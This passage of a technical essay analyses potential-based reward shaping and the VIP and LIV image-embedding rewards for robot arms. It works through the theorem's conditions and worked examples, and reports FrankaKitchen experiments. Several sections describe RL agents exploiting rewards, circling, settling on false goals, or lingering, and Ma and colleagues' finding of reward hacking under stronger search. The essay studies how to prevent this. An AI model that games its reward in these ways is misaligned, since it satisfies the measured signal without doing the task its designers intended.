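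They set the angle to the goal at 180° everywhere outside the radius and rewarded each reduction in it. An agent that enters with the goal 120° to one side now gains 60°, gains another 120° by turning to face the goal, and loses all 180° when it leaves. Agents no longer exploited the reward. With the same image network, the success rate barely changed (60.6 percent before, 59.9 after), but a score that also counts how direct the route was rose from 27.9 to 33.5. The new reward leaves out γ, so the 1999 theorem covers it only for γ = 1.

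### The converse

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a shaping reward F does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and task reward, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task.

A shaping reward F that does not come from a potential can change which behavior is best. Suppose two routes lead from the same start to the same end in the same number of steps, and F adds 3 more reward in total along the left one. No potential Φ can produce this gap, because for N steps both totals would be γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). If the task reward totals 1 on the right route and 0 on the left, the right route is better, but adding F makes the left route's total higher by 2.

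The converse concerns the worst case, so a shaping reward that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a bonus for progress does no harm if the agent can never move backwards. The designer has to know that, however, and some kinds of knowledge do not help. *Calculus on MDPs (2022)* considers designers who know which states can follow which, and so can rule out jumps between distant states. It shows that potential-based rewards are still the only safe additions, under an assumption about what the different actions can do.

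One common alternative to potential-based shaping is a bonus that the agent can collect only once, for reaching a milestone. This prevents circling, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, it can still change which route is best. Another common alternative is to shrink the shaping reward to zero during training, which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2022, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The final stage of training then uses only the task reward, so the form of the shaping reward no longer matters.

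### The conditions

**There must be a task reward.** The theorem guarantees that R + F has the same optimal policies as R. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under R, and therefore also under F. The telescoping sum confirms this, since lifting the cube, hovering above it and pointing at the ceiling all have a return of −Φ(s₀). The discounted difference on its own therefore doesn't favor any behavior over another. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes the same point about episodes that end at a goal, where the incentive to finish has to come from the task reward.

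**The discounts must match.** Devlin and Kudenko specify that the γ in the shaping reward must equal the γ in the agent's learning rule. If the shaping reward uses another factor g, the potentials no longer cancel, and the agent keeps an extra reward of (g − γ)Φ(s) each time it enters a state s. With g = 0.95, γ = 0.99 and positive potentials, the agent loses 0.04 times the potential of the state it enters at every step, so it is penalized most for staying in the states with the highest potential. If g is larger than γ, as in the plain difference, where g = 1, the agent is rewarded for staying in them.

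**The potential must be zero where an episode ends.** An agent that stops after N steps enters its last state but never leaves it, so shaping adds that state's potential but never subtracts it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the return with shaping is the original return minus Φ(s₀) plus γᴺΦ(s_N). The last term depends on where the agent stops, and therefore on its actions.

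In his counterexample, an agent can end the episode in either of two states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the state with the reward of 100. With shaping, it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. A false goal has the same effect if the episode can end there. Grześ had once proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this only moves the problem to the states one step before the end. Setting the last potential to zero solves it, because the last shaping reward then subtracts the potential the agent has accumulated.

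Grześ, and later Müller and Kudenko, also set the potential to zero when an episode ends only because of a time limit, whereas Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential because the task itself has not ended. The right choice depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm counts no reward after the time limit, the leftover potential distorts the return, so it should be set to zero. Many algorithms instead add an estimate of the return that would have followed. That estimate already contains −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover potential. The leftover potential has weight γ^N, which is only 0.04 for 324 steps with γ = 0.99 but 0.36 for 50 steps with γ = 0.98. The wrong choice therefore matters much more in short robot episodes.

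Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode has side effects that depend on the potential's sign. If potentials are positive, the reward for the last step into the goal is the task reward minus Φ(s), so a potential of 0.95 just before the goal leaves 0.05 of a task reward of 1. If they are negative, as S is, every ending, even a bad one, adds a positive shaping reward. Halfway across Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total however it ends, so dying is never optimal. But an agent has to learn this, and early in training, agents with straight-line distance as the potential died in the lava more than twice as often.

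**A changing potential must keep its old values.** The original theorem assumes a fixed Φ. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that in current systems the information behind the shaping often changes during training, for example when a predictive model improves. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the program evaluates each potential at the time when the agent arrives in the state:

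F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the arrival times. Suppose a state has a potential of 2 when the arm arrives, and an update raises it to 3 before the arm leaves. The program has to subtract the old value, 2. If it subtracts 3, the two entries for that state no longer cancel and the arm loses 1, with the usual discount. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule the potential never has to settle down, and they demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

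Algorithms that learn repeatedly from stored experience can also stay consistent by recomputing all the stored shaping rewards after each update, so that a single potential applies to the whole store. Müller and Kudenko (2026) do this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.

**The potential must be a function of the state.** A learned potential is computed from an image, and one physical state can produce several images. The gripper may hide the cube, or someone may bump the camera. The Q-value proof then fails as written because there is no single Φ(s) to subtract.

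The telescoping sum needs only one potential value for each moment, which the program adds when the agent arrives and subtracts when it leaves. Suppose the potential drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when the gripper covers the cube and recovers one step later. The arm loses about 0.5 and then gets about 0.5 back, so the best policy stays the same. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves a general version of this result, in which the potential can depend on anything as long as a condition on the boundary terms holds. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the same argument for an agent that sees a few squares of a grid, while its potential depends on its position in the whole grid.

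The cancellation fails if the program takes a new picture for each of the two uses and the camera moves in between. It also doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved if the potential depends on the action the agent is about to take, because the sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which varies with the first action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into a potential over states, actions and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

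Even when the shaping rewards cancel, occlusion makes learning harder because the arm receives a penalty for the step that hides the cube. That step may also be the one that brings the gripper into position to grasp it.

### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping does not guarantee fast learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem describes the policy that learning reaches if it succeeds, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

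Wiewiora's proof explains why. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. One agent starts with the values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. After a step with task reward r, the shaped agent corrects its entry in proportion to the error

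r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other agent's update rule contains no potentials, but its Q-values include them. Its value for the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and its value for the current state is higher by Φ(s), so both agents compute the same error. By induction, they make identical corrections at every step if they have the same experiences, and their Q-values always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, and nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between Q-values, so the agents also behave alike.

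Potential-based shaping is therefore a first guess at the values, which experience gradually overwrites. A wrong guess does no permanent harm, but the agent may need a very long time to correct it. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, the number of steps needed to first reach it can grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions if the initial values are too low. The growth is only polynomial if the values are too high and actions have predictable results.

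The equivalence between shaping and initializing the values with the potential is exact when the values are stored in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so a designer cannot simply write the potential into it, and correcting the value of one state changes the values of others. Devlin and Kudenko also showed that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because the initial values cannot include later changes.

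The ideal potential Φ is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, all state values in the shaped task are zero. An optimal action has an expected reward of 0 and any other action has a lower one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Ng, Harada and Russell took this as a reason to choose potentials that approximate V*. A perfectly trained VIP network would supply V* as the potential for a task with a reward of −1 per step until the goal.

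Even V* can fail as a potential if the agent's initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V* as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid world, and agents that started with Q-values of 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps. With initial values of 1, every action at first turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. With initial values of −1, a bad action with a reward of −0.05 looks better than any untried action, so the agent keeps repeating it. Agents that started at zero learned quickly, although their performance took much longer to stabilise.

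### When the potential misleads

Learned potentials are seldom close to V*, and their errors steer exploration. In their grid worlds, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls and lava, with one based on the length of the shortest open path. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and applied the exact formula with zero potential at the goal and in the lava. On the lava task, agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with either the straight-line potential or the task reward alone. The straight-line potential showed no detectable advantage over the task reward alone.

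The theorem applies equally to both potentials, so they differ only in how they direct the search. Straight-line distance leads the agent to the barrier, and the agent may then have to move away from the goal to reach the opening. A false goal could mislead a robot arm in a similar way.

A potential can also give the wrong signal for small movements even when it ranks states correctly. With a potential of −20 and γ = 0.98, staying put earns a shaping reward of 0.98 × (−20) + 20 = 0.4. A step away from the goal that lowers the potential to −20.2 still earns about 0.2. Positive potentials can instead penalize small improvements. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids both problems. They suggest exponentially growing potentials, which give the correct sign to smaller changes.

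A simpler adjustment is to add a constant c to every potential except the zero at the end. This lowers the reward for each ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and the reward for the last step by c. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the return of every episode that ends in a terminal state falls by exactly c, so the ranking of these episodes stays the same. The agent still learns differently, because individual rewards affect its behavior long before it has learned to estimate returns. If potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, waiting gives a small reward. Adding 1 turns that reward into a small penalty, but it also greatly reduces the reward for the step into the goal.

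Müller and Kudenko derived the constant that fits a given task reward and a given set of initial Q-values. In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, they tried three initial values with several constants, and only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, even the matching constant gave erratic results. The constant made the potentials so negative that ending an episode in any way brought a large bonus, and some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

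The constant also mattered for neural networks. Only two of the tested constants produced agents that reliably solved Mountain Car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The better of the two offset the penalty of 1 per step.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task with a wall, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a view of 5 × 5 squares got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal. The loops persisted after they shifted the potential to remove a suspected cause, the small reward for waiting, even though circling is never optimal under the resulting reward.

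## What the VIP and LIV reward optimizes

The 1999 theorem applies when a designer adds a discounted difference to a task reward. VIP's reward is an undiscounted difference, and in VIP's experiments it replaces the task reward. Ma and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem and write that their reward "preserves the optimal policy". It does, but that policy is optimal for a different reward from the one that defines the task.

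### The identity behind the claim

Ma and colleagues split the plain difference into two parts:

S(next) − S(current) = (1 − γ)S(next) + [γS(next) − S(current)]

The two sides are equal for any γ because the two γS(next) terms on the right cancel. For a step from distance 10 to distance 9.8 with γ = 0.98, the first part is −0.196 and the bracket is 0.396, which add up to 0.2. The relevant γ is the one in the robot's learning algorithm, which need not equal the 0.98 in VIP's training loss.

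The bracketed term has the form the theorem requires, with S as the potential. The other term, (1 − γ)S(next), rewards being close to the goal in the embedding and serves as the task reward. The theorem therefore guarantees that the plain difference has the same optimal policies as this distance reward. Whether the cube leaves the table affects both rewards only through S. If the embedding places a raised, empty gripper closest to the goal photograph, then raising the empty gripper is the optimal policy under both rewards.

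Bahrpeyma distinguishes methods that add to a task reward from methods that replace it. He notes that when a method replaces the reward, invariance with respect to the original task is undefined unless an explicit construction links the two rewards. VIP replaces the task reward.

An exact S would supply the link. Suppose actions have predictable results, the robot can stay at the goal, and the goal is K steps away. After t steps, no policy can be closer than K − t steps, and the fastest route is exactly that close. It therefore has the highest possible S at every step, which makes it optimal for both the raw distance reward and the plain difference. But this argument depends entirely on S being accurate, whereas the theorem is appealing because it holds for any potential, however bad.

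With γ below 1, the plain difference is not potential-based in the sense of the theorem, although the LIV paper calls it a "potential-based reward". If it were, some potential Φ would satisfy S(next) − S(current) = γΦ(next) − Φ(current) for every step. When the robot stands still, the left side is 0 and the right side is −(1 − γ)Φ(current), so Φ would have to be 0 in every state where the robot can stand still. The reward for moving between two such states would then always be 0, but it isn't when their S values differ. The converse of the theorem therefore applies, and adding the plain difference changes which policy is best for some tasks.

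### Four returns

The robot's training objective depends on how its algorithm adds up the rewards. Let S₀ be the value of S at the start and Sₜ its value after t steps.

**Without discounting, over a fixed number of steps T**, every value except the first and the last cancels:

G = S_T − S₀

Only the last image affects the score, so the robot gains nothing by reaching the goal sooner, and it gets full credit for a state it cannot hold, such as a cube tossed into the air just before time runs out. Some of VIP's own experiments score actions this way. They use a planner that tries 32 sequences of 12 actions in the simulator before each move, and Ma and colleagues point out that a sequence's score amounts to the negative goal distance at its last image.

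**With discounting**, the plain differences no longer cancel completely:

G = (S₁ − S₀) + γ(S₂ − S₁) + γ²(S₃ − S₂) + …

The value S₁ appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, which leaves (1 − γ)S₁. In the same way, S₂ is left with weight γ(1 − γ), and so on:

G = −S₀ + (1 − γ)[S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …]

The weights 1 − γ, γ(1 − γ), γ²(1 − γ) and so on add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of all future values of S, minus the value at the start. With γ = 0.98, about half the weight falls on the first 35 steps. A robot that maximizes this return tries to look close to the goal soon and keep looking close. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Robo-Dopamine*.

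The future values stay in the return because the shaping uses a discount factor of 1 and the return uses γ. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately use different discounts for the two when they train language agents, so that progress along the way affects the return.

**The discounted difference without a task reward** gives a return of G = −S₀ if the attempt never ends. This return depends only on the starting state, so every policy is optimal. If a time limit ends the attempt after T steps, the return is γᵀS_T − S₀ unless the program sets the last potential to zero.

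With no task reward, only this leftover term distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when a task gives reward only at the goal, setting the last potential to zero gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return. The paper's method leaves the last potential unchanged.

**Adding a task reward** adds the task's discounted return to any of these formulas. With the discounted difference, and a last potential of zero if the attempt ends, the other terms sum to a constant, so only the task reward affects which behavior is best. With the plain difference, the best behavior depends on how large the task reward is relative to the weighted average of S.

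On a real robot, Ma and colleagues used the reward differently from any of these formulas. They trained a policy to imitate recorded actions and weighted each action by exp(τR), where R is the plain difference in S over that single step and τ is a constant, 0.1 in three of the four tasks. With τ = 0.1, a step that raises S by 5 counts 1.65 times as much as a step that leaves it unchanged. This method never adds up rewards over time, so a theorem about returns doesn't apply to it. Its success depends on whether S rises at the useful moments in the recordings.

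### A false goal one step away

Suppose a robot starts at a learned distance of 10 from the goal. A false goal at distance 2 is one step away, perhaps because the empty gripper only has to match the pose in the photograph. The true goal, at distance 0, is 50 steps away, and each step toward it reduces the distance by 0.2. The robot can stay at either place indefinitely. The discount factor γ is 0.98, and the task reward, if there is one, is 1, given once on success.

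| Reward | Return at the false goal | Return at the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, undiscounted | 8 | 10 |
| Plain difference, discounted | 8 | 6.36 |
| Plain difference plus task reward, discounted | 8 | 6.73 |
| Discounted difference | 10 | 10 |
| Discounted difference plus task reward | 10 | 10.37 |

With the plain difference, the false goal gives a reward of 8 at once and nothing afterwards. The true goal gives 0.2 at each of 50 steps, and discounting reduces the total from 10 to 0.2 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) / 0.02 = 6.36. The false goal therefore has the higher return, even though S is correctly higher at the true goal.

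With the discounted difference, the step to the false goal gives 0.98 × (−2) + 10 = 8.04. Each further step there gives 0.04, for a discounted total of 1.96, so the return is 10. The route to the true goal also returns 10, so any success bonus, however small, makes its return higher.

With the plain difference, the discounted bonus must exceed the gap of 1.64. The bonus arrives with the fiftieth reward, so discounting multiplies it by 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 0.37, and it must exceed about 4.4 before discounting. The usual task reward of 1 is too small. If the robot instead receives the task reward at every step for as long as the task stays done, about 0.09 per step is enough.

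The required bonus grows quickly with the length of the task. If the true goal is 100 steps away and each step reduces the distance by 0.1, the bonus must exceed about 27, because the return without it falls to 4.34 and only 14 percent of the bonus remains after discounting. The bonus must also grow in proportion to the embedding's distances. If all the distances in the 50-step example were three times as large, the bonus would have to exceed about 13. VIP's training loss does not fix the scale of these distances, so a bonus that is sufficient with one trained network may be far too small with another.

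Assuming equal steps also slightly overstates the true goal's return under VIP. An ideally trained VIP network gives small rewards far from the goal and larger ones close to it, so more of the reward comes late, when discounting has reduced its value. If the rewards over the 50 steps follow that pattern and still add up to 10, the true goal's return is 5.84 instead of 6.36, and the bonus must exceed 5.8.

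A larger γ helps. With γ = 0.99, the false goal still has the higher return, 8 against 7.90, but with 0.995 the true goal has 8.87. With a plain difference as the reward, the choice of γ can therefore determine whether the best policy does the task.

Even without a discount, a planner with a short horizon can still choose the false goal. Twelve steps along the true route reduce the distance from 10 to 7.6, for a total reward of 2.4, while the false goal gives 8. Once at the false goal, the robot would leave only if the planner found a sequence of 12 actions that ended at a distance below 2. The table's ranking of 10 over 8 assumes a horizon of all 50 steps.

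### When success looks further away than failure

In that example, S ranked the two places correctly, and the false goal won only because it was quicker to reach. The embedding can also rank them wrongly. Suppose the false goal is still one step away but is now at distance 1, while real success is at distance 1.5 and takes 50 equal steps to reach.

A successful outcome may not be at distance 0 from the goal, because the goal photograph shows one cube position under one light, and the robot's own success will look slightly different. On the real robot, Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all demonstrations and used the result as the goal embedding. This average may not match the embedding of any single image. If two successful last frames have the embeddings (0, 0) and (2, 0), their average is (1, 0), which is at distance 1 from both.

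Without discounting, the plain difference now gives the false goal 9 and success 8.5. More time, a longer planning horizon or a larger γ cannot fix this, because success ends at a lower S than the false goal. A task reward of more than 0.5 for success would make success score higher. With γ = 0.98, the plain difference gives the false goal 9 and success 5.40, and the task reward must exceed 9.7.

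The discounted difference still gives 10 for both if the attempt never ends or if the program sets the last potential to zero. Any success bonus then makes real success score higher, even with this wrong ranking, although the error in S can still slow learning.

### What the last potential changes

Leaving the last potential at the value of S makes even the discounted difference depend on where the attempt ends. If every attempt in the same example lasts 50 steps, the return is 10 − 0.98⁵⁰ × 1 = 9.64 for the false goal and 10 − 0.98⁵⁰ × 1.5 = 9.45 for success. For success to have the higher return, its task reward must exceed 0.49, which is γ times the difference between the two values of S. A task reward of 1 is enough here, but would not be if success were at distance 3 and the false goal at distance 1.

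A second problem appears if only success ends the attempt. Success after 50 steps has a return of 9.45 plus 0.37 for the task reward, or 9.83. A robot that hovers forever has a return of 10, because its leftover shrinks towards zero. Hovering therefore has a higher return than finishing, even though the reward has the theorem's form and includes a task reward. If the program sets the last potential to zero, success has a return of 10.37 and hovering still has 10.

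With the plain difference, the reward is 0 both for standing still and after an attempt has ended, so ending in a state and staying there forever have the same return. Neither part of VIP's identity has this property. For the arm that hovers at a closeness of 0.9, a reward equal to closeness gave a return of 90 for hovering and only 1 for finishing. The plain difference favors finishing, with a return of 0.1 against 0 for hovering.

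When episodes can end, the best policy for the raw distance reward is therefore not always the best policy for the plain difference. The identity still holds at each step, but the bracketed term leaves a final potential when the episode ends, and the theorem requires it to be zero. Breaking that condition happens to help in this example. Ma and colleagues' claim is safest for episodes that never end.

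### Adding a constant to S

VIP and LIV place their goals at different values. An image identical to the goal image has S = 0 in VIP and S = 50 in LIV, where S is the cosine divided by 1 − γ. For the plain difference, this offset makes no difference, since a constant c cancels:

(S(next) + c) − (S(current) + c) = S(next) − S(current)

In the discounted difference, the constant does not cancel, and each step gives (1 − γ)c less. With LIV's values and γ = 0.98, each step gives 1 less than it would with 50 subtracted from S. A robot that keeps matching the goal image perfectly gets −1 per step instead of 0. If episodes never end, every policy loses the same discounted total of 50, so the ranking does not change.

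If attempts can end and the program leaves the last potential at S, the loss depends on when they end. It is 9.1 if an attempt ends after 10 steps, 31.8 if it ends after 50, and 50 if it never ends. A robot could gain far more by triggering an early stop than by earning a task reward of 1. Setting the last potential to zero removes this incentive from the return.

The scale of LIV's values also matters for the plain difference, because dividing by 1 − γ turns a difference of 0.02 in cosine into a difference of 1 in S. Without discounting, a false goal therefore outweighs a task reward of 1 if its cosine is more than 0.02 above that of real success.

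Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential to adapt the discounted difference to the task reward and the initial Q-values. A constant added to S cancels out of the plain difference, so a designer would have to add it to the reward itself. Unlike the discounted difference, the plain difference always has the right sign as measured by S: positive for a step closer, negative for a step back and zero for waiting. This may make it easier to learn from early in training, but it loses the guarantee.

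### Circling

Without discounting, the plain difference sums to zero over a complete loop, but with discounting a loop can earn a little. In the bicycle comparison, S = −5 at A and S = −4 at B. If γ = 0.9, moving from A to B gives 1, and moving back gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore earns 0.1, while waiting at A earns nothing.

Swinging back and forth forever gives a return of 0.53, while moving to B and staying there gives 1. No loop gives a higher return than going directly to the loop's best state and stopping there, because the return is a weighted average of future S minus a constant. The bonus that rewarded only progress gave 5.3 for the same swinging, far more than for stopping.

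This protection depends on the robot being able to stop. If the robot is pushing a ball up a ramp, the ball rolls back whenever the robot lets go, and the goal is out of reach, then pushing the ball up repeatedly has a higher discounted return than leaving it at the bottom. This differs from the exploitation that sent the bicycle round its starting point, because the return stays below what the robot would get if the ball stayed at the top. Still, a plain difference makes every loop worthless only without discounting.

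### Lingering

The formula for the discounted plain difference contains a sum of future values of S, so whether it rewards lingering near the goal depends on what finishing involves. If one safe step takes the robot from distance 1 to distance 0, finishing raises every later value of S, and hovering gives a lower return.

Risk can reverse this. Suppose an arm holds a cube at distance 1 from the goal. One more movement completes the task with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 the cube falls out of reach and the robot stays at distance 10 for good. The expected plain difference for trying is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so hovering, which earns 0, is better. Adding a task reward of 1 for success raises the expected total for trying to −0.2, which is still worse than hovering. Under the task reward alone, trying is better, because an arm that hovers forever never succeeds. The discounted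 difference keeps that preference when the final potential is set to zero.

A detour can have the same effect. Suppose the arm has a bad grip at distance 1 and must put the cube down and grasp it again. Its distance rises to 3 at the first step and stays there until it falls to 0 at the end. The robot therefore receives a reward of −2 at the first step and +3 at the last. With γ = 0.98, the discounted total is positive if the last step comes 20 steps after the first, but negative if it comes 21 steps after. Without discounting, the total is 1 however long the detour takes, as long as the robot finishes before time runs out.

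Finally, the reward gives the robot no incentive to finish if S does not rise on completion. The network may give a cube hovering a millimetre above a plate the same embedding as a cube resting on it. Lingering then overlaps with the false goal, because the embedding does not distinguish hovering from success.

The table compares the best policies under each reward when the robot can complete the task and every loop contains states where it can stop. "Undiscounted" refers to attempts of fixed length, and the discounted difference without a task reward is for attempts that never end.

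| Reward | Circling | False goal | Lingering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, undiscounted | Earns nothing | Best if no state within reach has a higher S | Can be best if finishing is risky or does not raise S |
| Plain difference, discounted | No better than stopping at the loop's best state | Can be best even if success has a higher S | Can be best if finishing is risky, needs a long detour or does not raise S |
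| Plain difference plus task reward, discounted | No better than stopping at the loop's best state | Can be best if the task reward is too small | Can be best if the task reward is too small |
| Discounted difference, no task reward | As good as success | As good as success | As good as success |
| Discounted difference plus task reward, last potential zero | Never best | Never best | Never best |
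| Discounted difference plus task reward, last potential left at S | Can be best if it delays a costly ending | Can be best if its S is higher than at success | Can be best if S is negative at success |

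## Results when the embedding reward is the only reward

In most of their control experiments with VIP and LIV, Ma and colleagues gave the robot no task reward, so its success depended on S alone. The success rates date from 2022 and 2023 and are now outdated, but the VIP experiments remain useful. Every embedding in them supplied a reward of the same form, the plain difference in distance to the goal, so they help show how much success depends on the distance itself.

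### A planner that looks only at the last image

In the first group of tests, the robot did not learn anything. A planner called *model predictive path integral control*, or MPPI, chose each move by simulating alternatives. It starts from a provisional sequence of actions, makes many copies and adds random noise to each copy. It then simulates all the copies, scores the results and averages the copies into a new plan. *Sampling at Scale* (2026) gives the weights for this average, which grow exponentially as a sequence's cost falls. With a score in place of a cost, the formula is

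weight = exp(α · score) / (sum of exp(α · score) over all sequences)

The constant α determines how strongly the best sequences dominate. The robot carries out only the first action of the new plan, and the planner then starts again from the new state (*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, 2026). *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), an early paper on the method, contrasts this forward simulation with classical optimal control, which works backwards in time. MPPI needs only the scores, so any program can compute them, including an image network.

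For a plan of 12 actions, the undiscounted plain differences add up to S₁₂ − S₀. All candidate plans start from the same image, so S₀ cancels out of the weights. If the arm starts at distance 10 from the goal and three plans end at distances 8, 7 and 6, their scores are 2, 3 and 4, and with α = 1 their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Scoring them by −8, −7 and −6 gives the same weights. For this planner, the plain difference is therefore equivalent to scoring each plan by the negative embedding distance at its last planned image.

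Summing the raw distances would rank some plans differently, because the sum includes the distance at every step. A plan that drops to distance 8 at once and stays there would beat one that stays at 10 for eleven steps and then drops to 7, while the difference between the starting and final distances favors the second plan.

Ma and colleagues ran each candidate plan in the simulator itself, so the predicted outcome of each plan was exact. If the arm failed, either the search had failed to find a good plan or the embedding had ranked the resulting images wrongly.

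### VIP in a simulated kitchen

Ma and colleagues ran the tests in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm with seven joints does tasks such as opening a microwave or sliding a cabinet door. They used 12 tasks, three camera positions and three random seeds, for a total of 108 runs per embedding. The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration, so it showed the arm's final pose as well as the object's final position.

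Each task had an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the arm started where it had been at the 20th frame of the demonstration, usually close to the object, and had 50 steps. In the hard version, it started above the edge of the stove in every task and had 100 steps.

With the default 32 candidate plans per move, VIP solved about 30 percent of the tasks. It did much better than R3M, CLIP, MoCo and the ResNet50 trained to classify photographs, and only VIP made more than trivial progress from the hard starts. These success rates are cumulative, so a run that completes the task counts as a success even if the arm later undoes it, for example by opening the microwave and then knocking it shut.

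Ma and colleagues then gave the planner more candidate plans per move. VIP's success rate rose steadily to 44 percent, while R3M and ResNet50, the strongest alternatives, often did worse than before. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking. They suggest that distance under the alternatives has many local minima unrelated to progress, and that a stronger planner finds these minima more easily.

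More search can hurt when the plans with the highest S don't make real progress. Suppose one random plan in 50 ends at a false goal with a very high S. The chance of finding at least one such plan is 48 percent among 32 plans and 92 percent among 128. A larger search also finds more plans that make real progress, but this helps only if those plans have a higher S than the false goal.

Ma and colleagues varied only the embedding, keeping the same planner and always using the plain difference in distance to the goal as the reward. The form of the reward therefore cannot explain why VIP improved with more search while others got worse. Using the plain difference did not prevent the weaker embeddings from getting worse, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether another form would have helped them.

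Training on Ego4D video was not enough by itself to match VIP. Ma and colleagues also trained MoCo and a *masked autoencoder*, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, on this video. Both remained far below VIP, although the masked autoencoder also improved with more search. Better image features do not seem to explain VIP's advantage either. When policies used the embeddings only as input and learned by imitating demonstrations, R3M reached 55.9 percent success and VIP 53.6 percent, averaged over 12 simulated tasks. R3M's embeddings were thus about as useful as VIP's as input to a policy, but much worse for measuring the distance to a goal.

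### Where the arm and the objects ended up

Because a success rate does not show how the failures happened, Ma and colleagues also recorded, after every step, how far the arm and the object were from their positions in the goal image. Both distances fell fairly reliably across tasks and cameras with VIP, but the arm's distance rose on average with several of the other embeddings.

These measurements help distinguish kinds of failure. An arm that copies the pose in the goal image without touching the object reduces its own error but leaves the object's error unchanged. VIP reduced both, so copying the pose was probably not its usual result in these tests. Some of the other embeddings failed even at the easier task of matching the arm's pose, leading the arm further from it although it was plainly visible in the goal image.

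Ma and colleagues also compared VIP's reward with the kitchen's hand-made dense reward on each step of the easy runs. The hand-made reward combines the errors of the object and the arm with bonuses for approaching the object and for having it nearly in place. In 8 of the 12 tasks, the two rewards correlated strongly from at least one camera, with R² as high as 0.95.

This result is encouraging, but it uses the best of three cameras for each task, and a user without a hand-made reward for comparison would not know which camera to choose. A strong correlation may also come partly from the arm's position, because two of the four components of the hand-made reward depend on it. The comparison covers steps that VIP's own planner produced, and even there Ma and colleagues found disagreements between VIP's reward and the hand-made one. The disagreements were more severe for R3M.

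### Learning by trial and error in the same kitchen

MPPI plans only 12 steps ahead and uses nothing from earlier attempts, so it can get stuck where every short plan increases the distance. Ma and colleagues thought reinforcement learning might get past such places. They trained policies with *natural policy gradient*, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy to make actions with higher returns more likely. Training lasted 500,000 steps from the easy starts and 1 million from the hard ones.

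In this experiment, VIP's embedding was both the policy's input and the source of the reward. Overall success was about 40 percent, far higher than with the other embeddings. A policy with the same VIP input but a reward only for success solved none of the tasks. Since only the reward differed, this comparison shows that an arm can learn tasks from the plain difference in distance that it does not learn from a success reward alone in the same amount of practice.

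However, the 40 percent is a cumulative maximum. Every 10,000 steps, Ma and colleagues tested each combination of task, camera and seed in 50 attempts, and they reported the best success rate so far. A run of 500,000 steps includes 50 such tests, and taking the best of them favors lucky results. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 10 percent and the maximum were taken separately for each combination, the best of 50 tests would typically show about 20 percent.

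More importantly, the curve plots the highest success rate so far, so it cannot fall if a policy later learns to exploit the reward. A policy may first learn to open the door and then discover an easier state with a higher S. If it succeeded in half of its attempts after 200,000 steps and in none at the end, the curve would still finish at 50 percent. The result therefore shows that VIP's reward led to working policies at some point in training, but not that they still worked when training ended.

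### Instructions instead of goal images

Ma and colleagues tested LIV's reward by planning towards goals described in words. On five FrankaKitchen tasks, they used MPPI to compare 128 sequences of 50 actions in the true simulator. They first moved the gripper close to the object with a fixed sequence of movements, because random search rarely got there.

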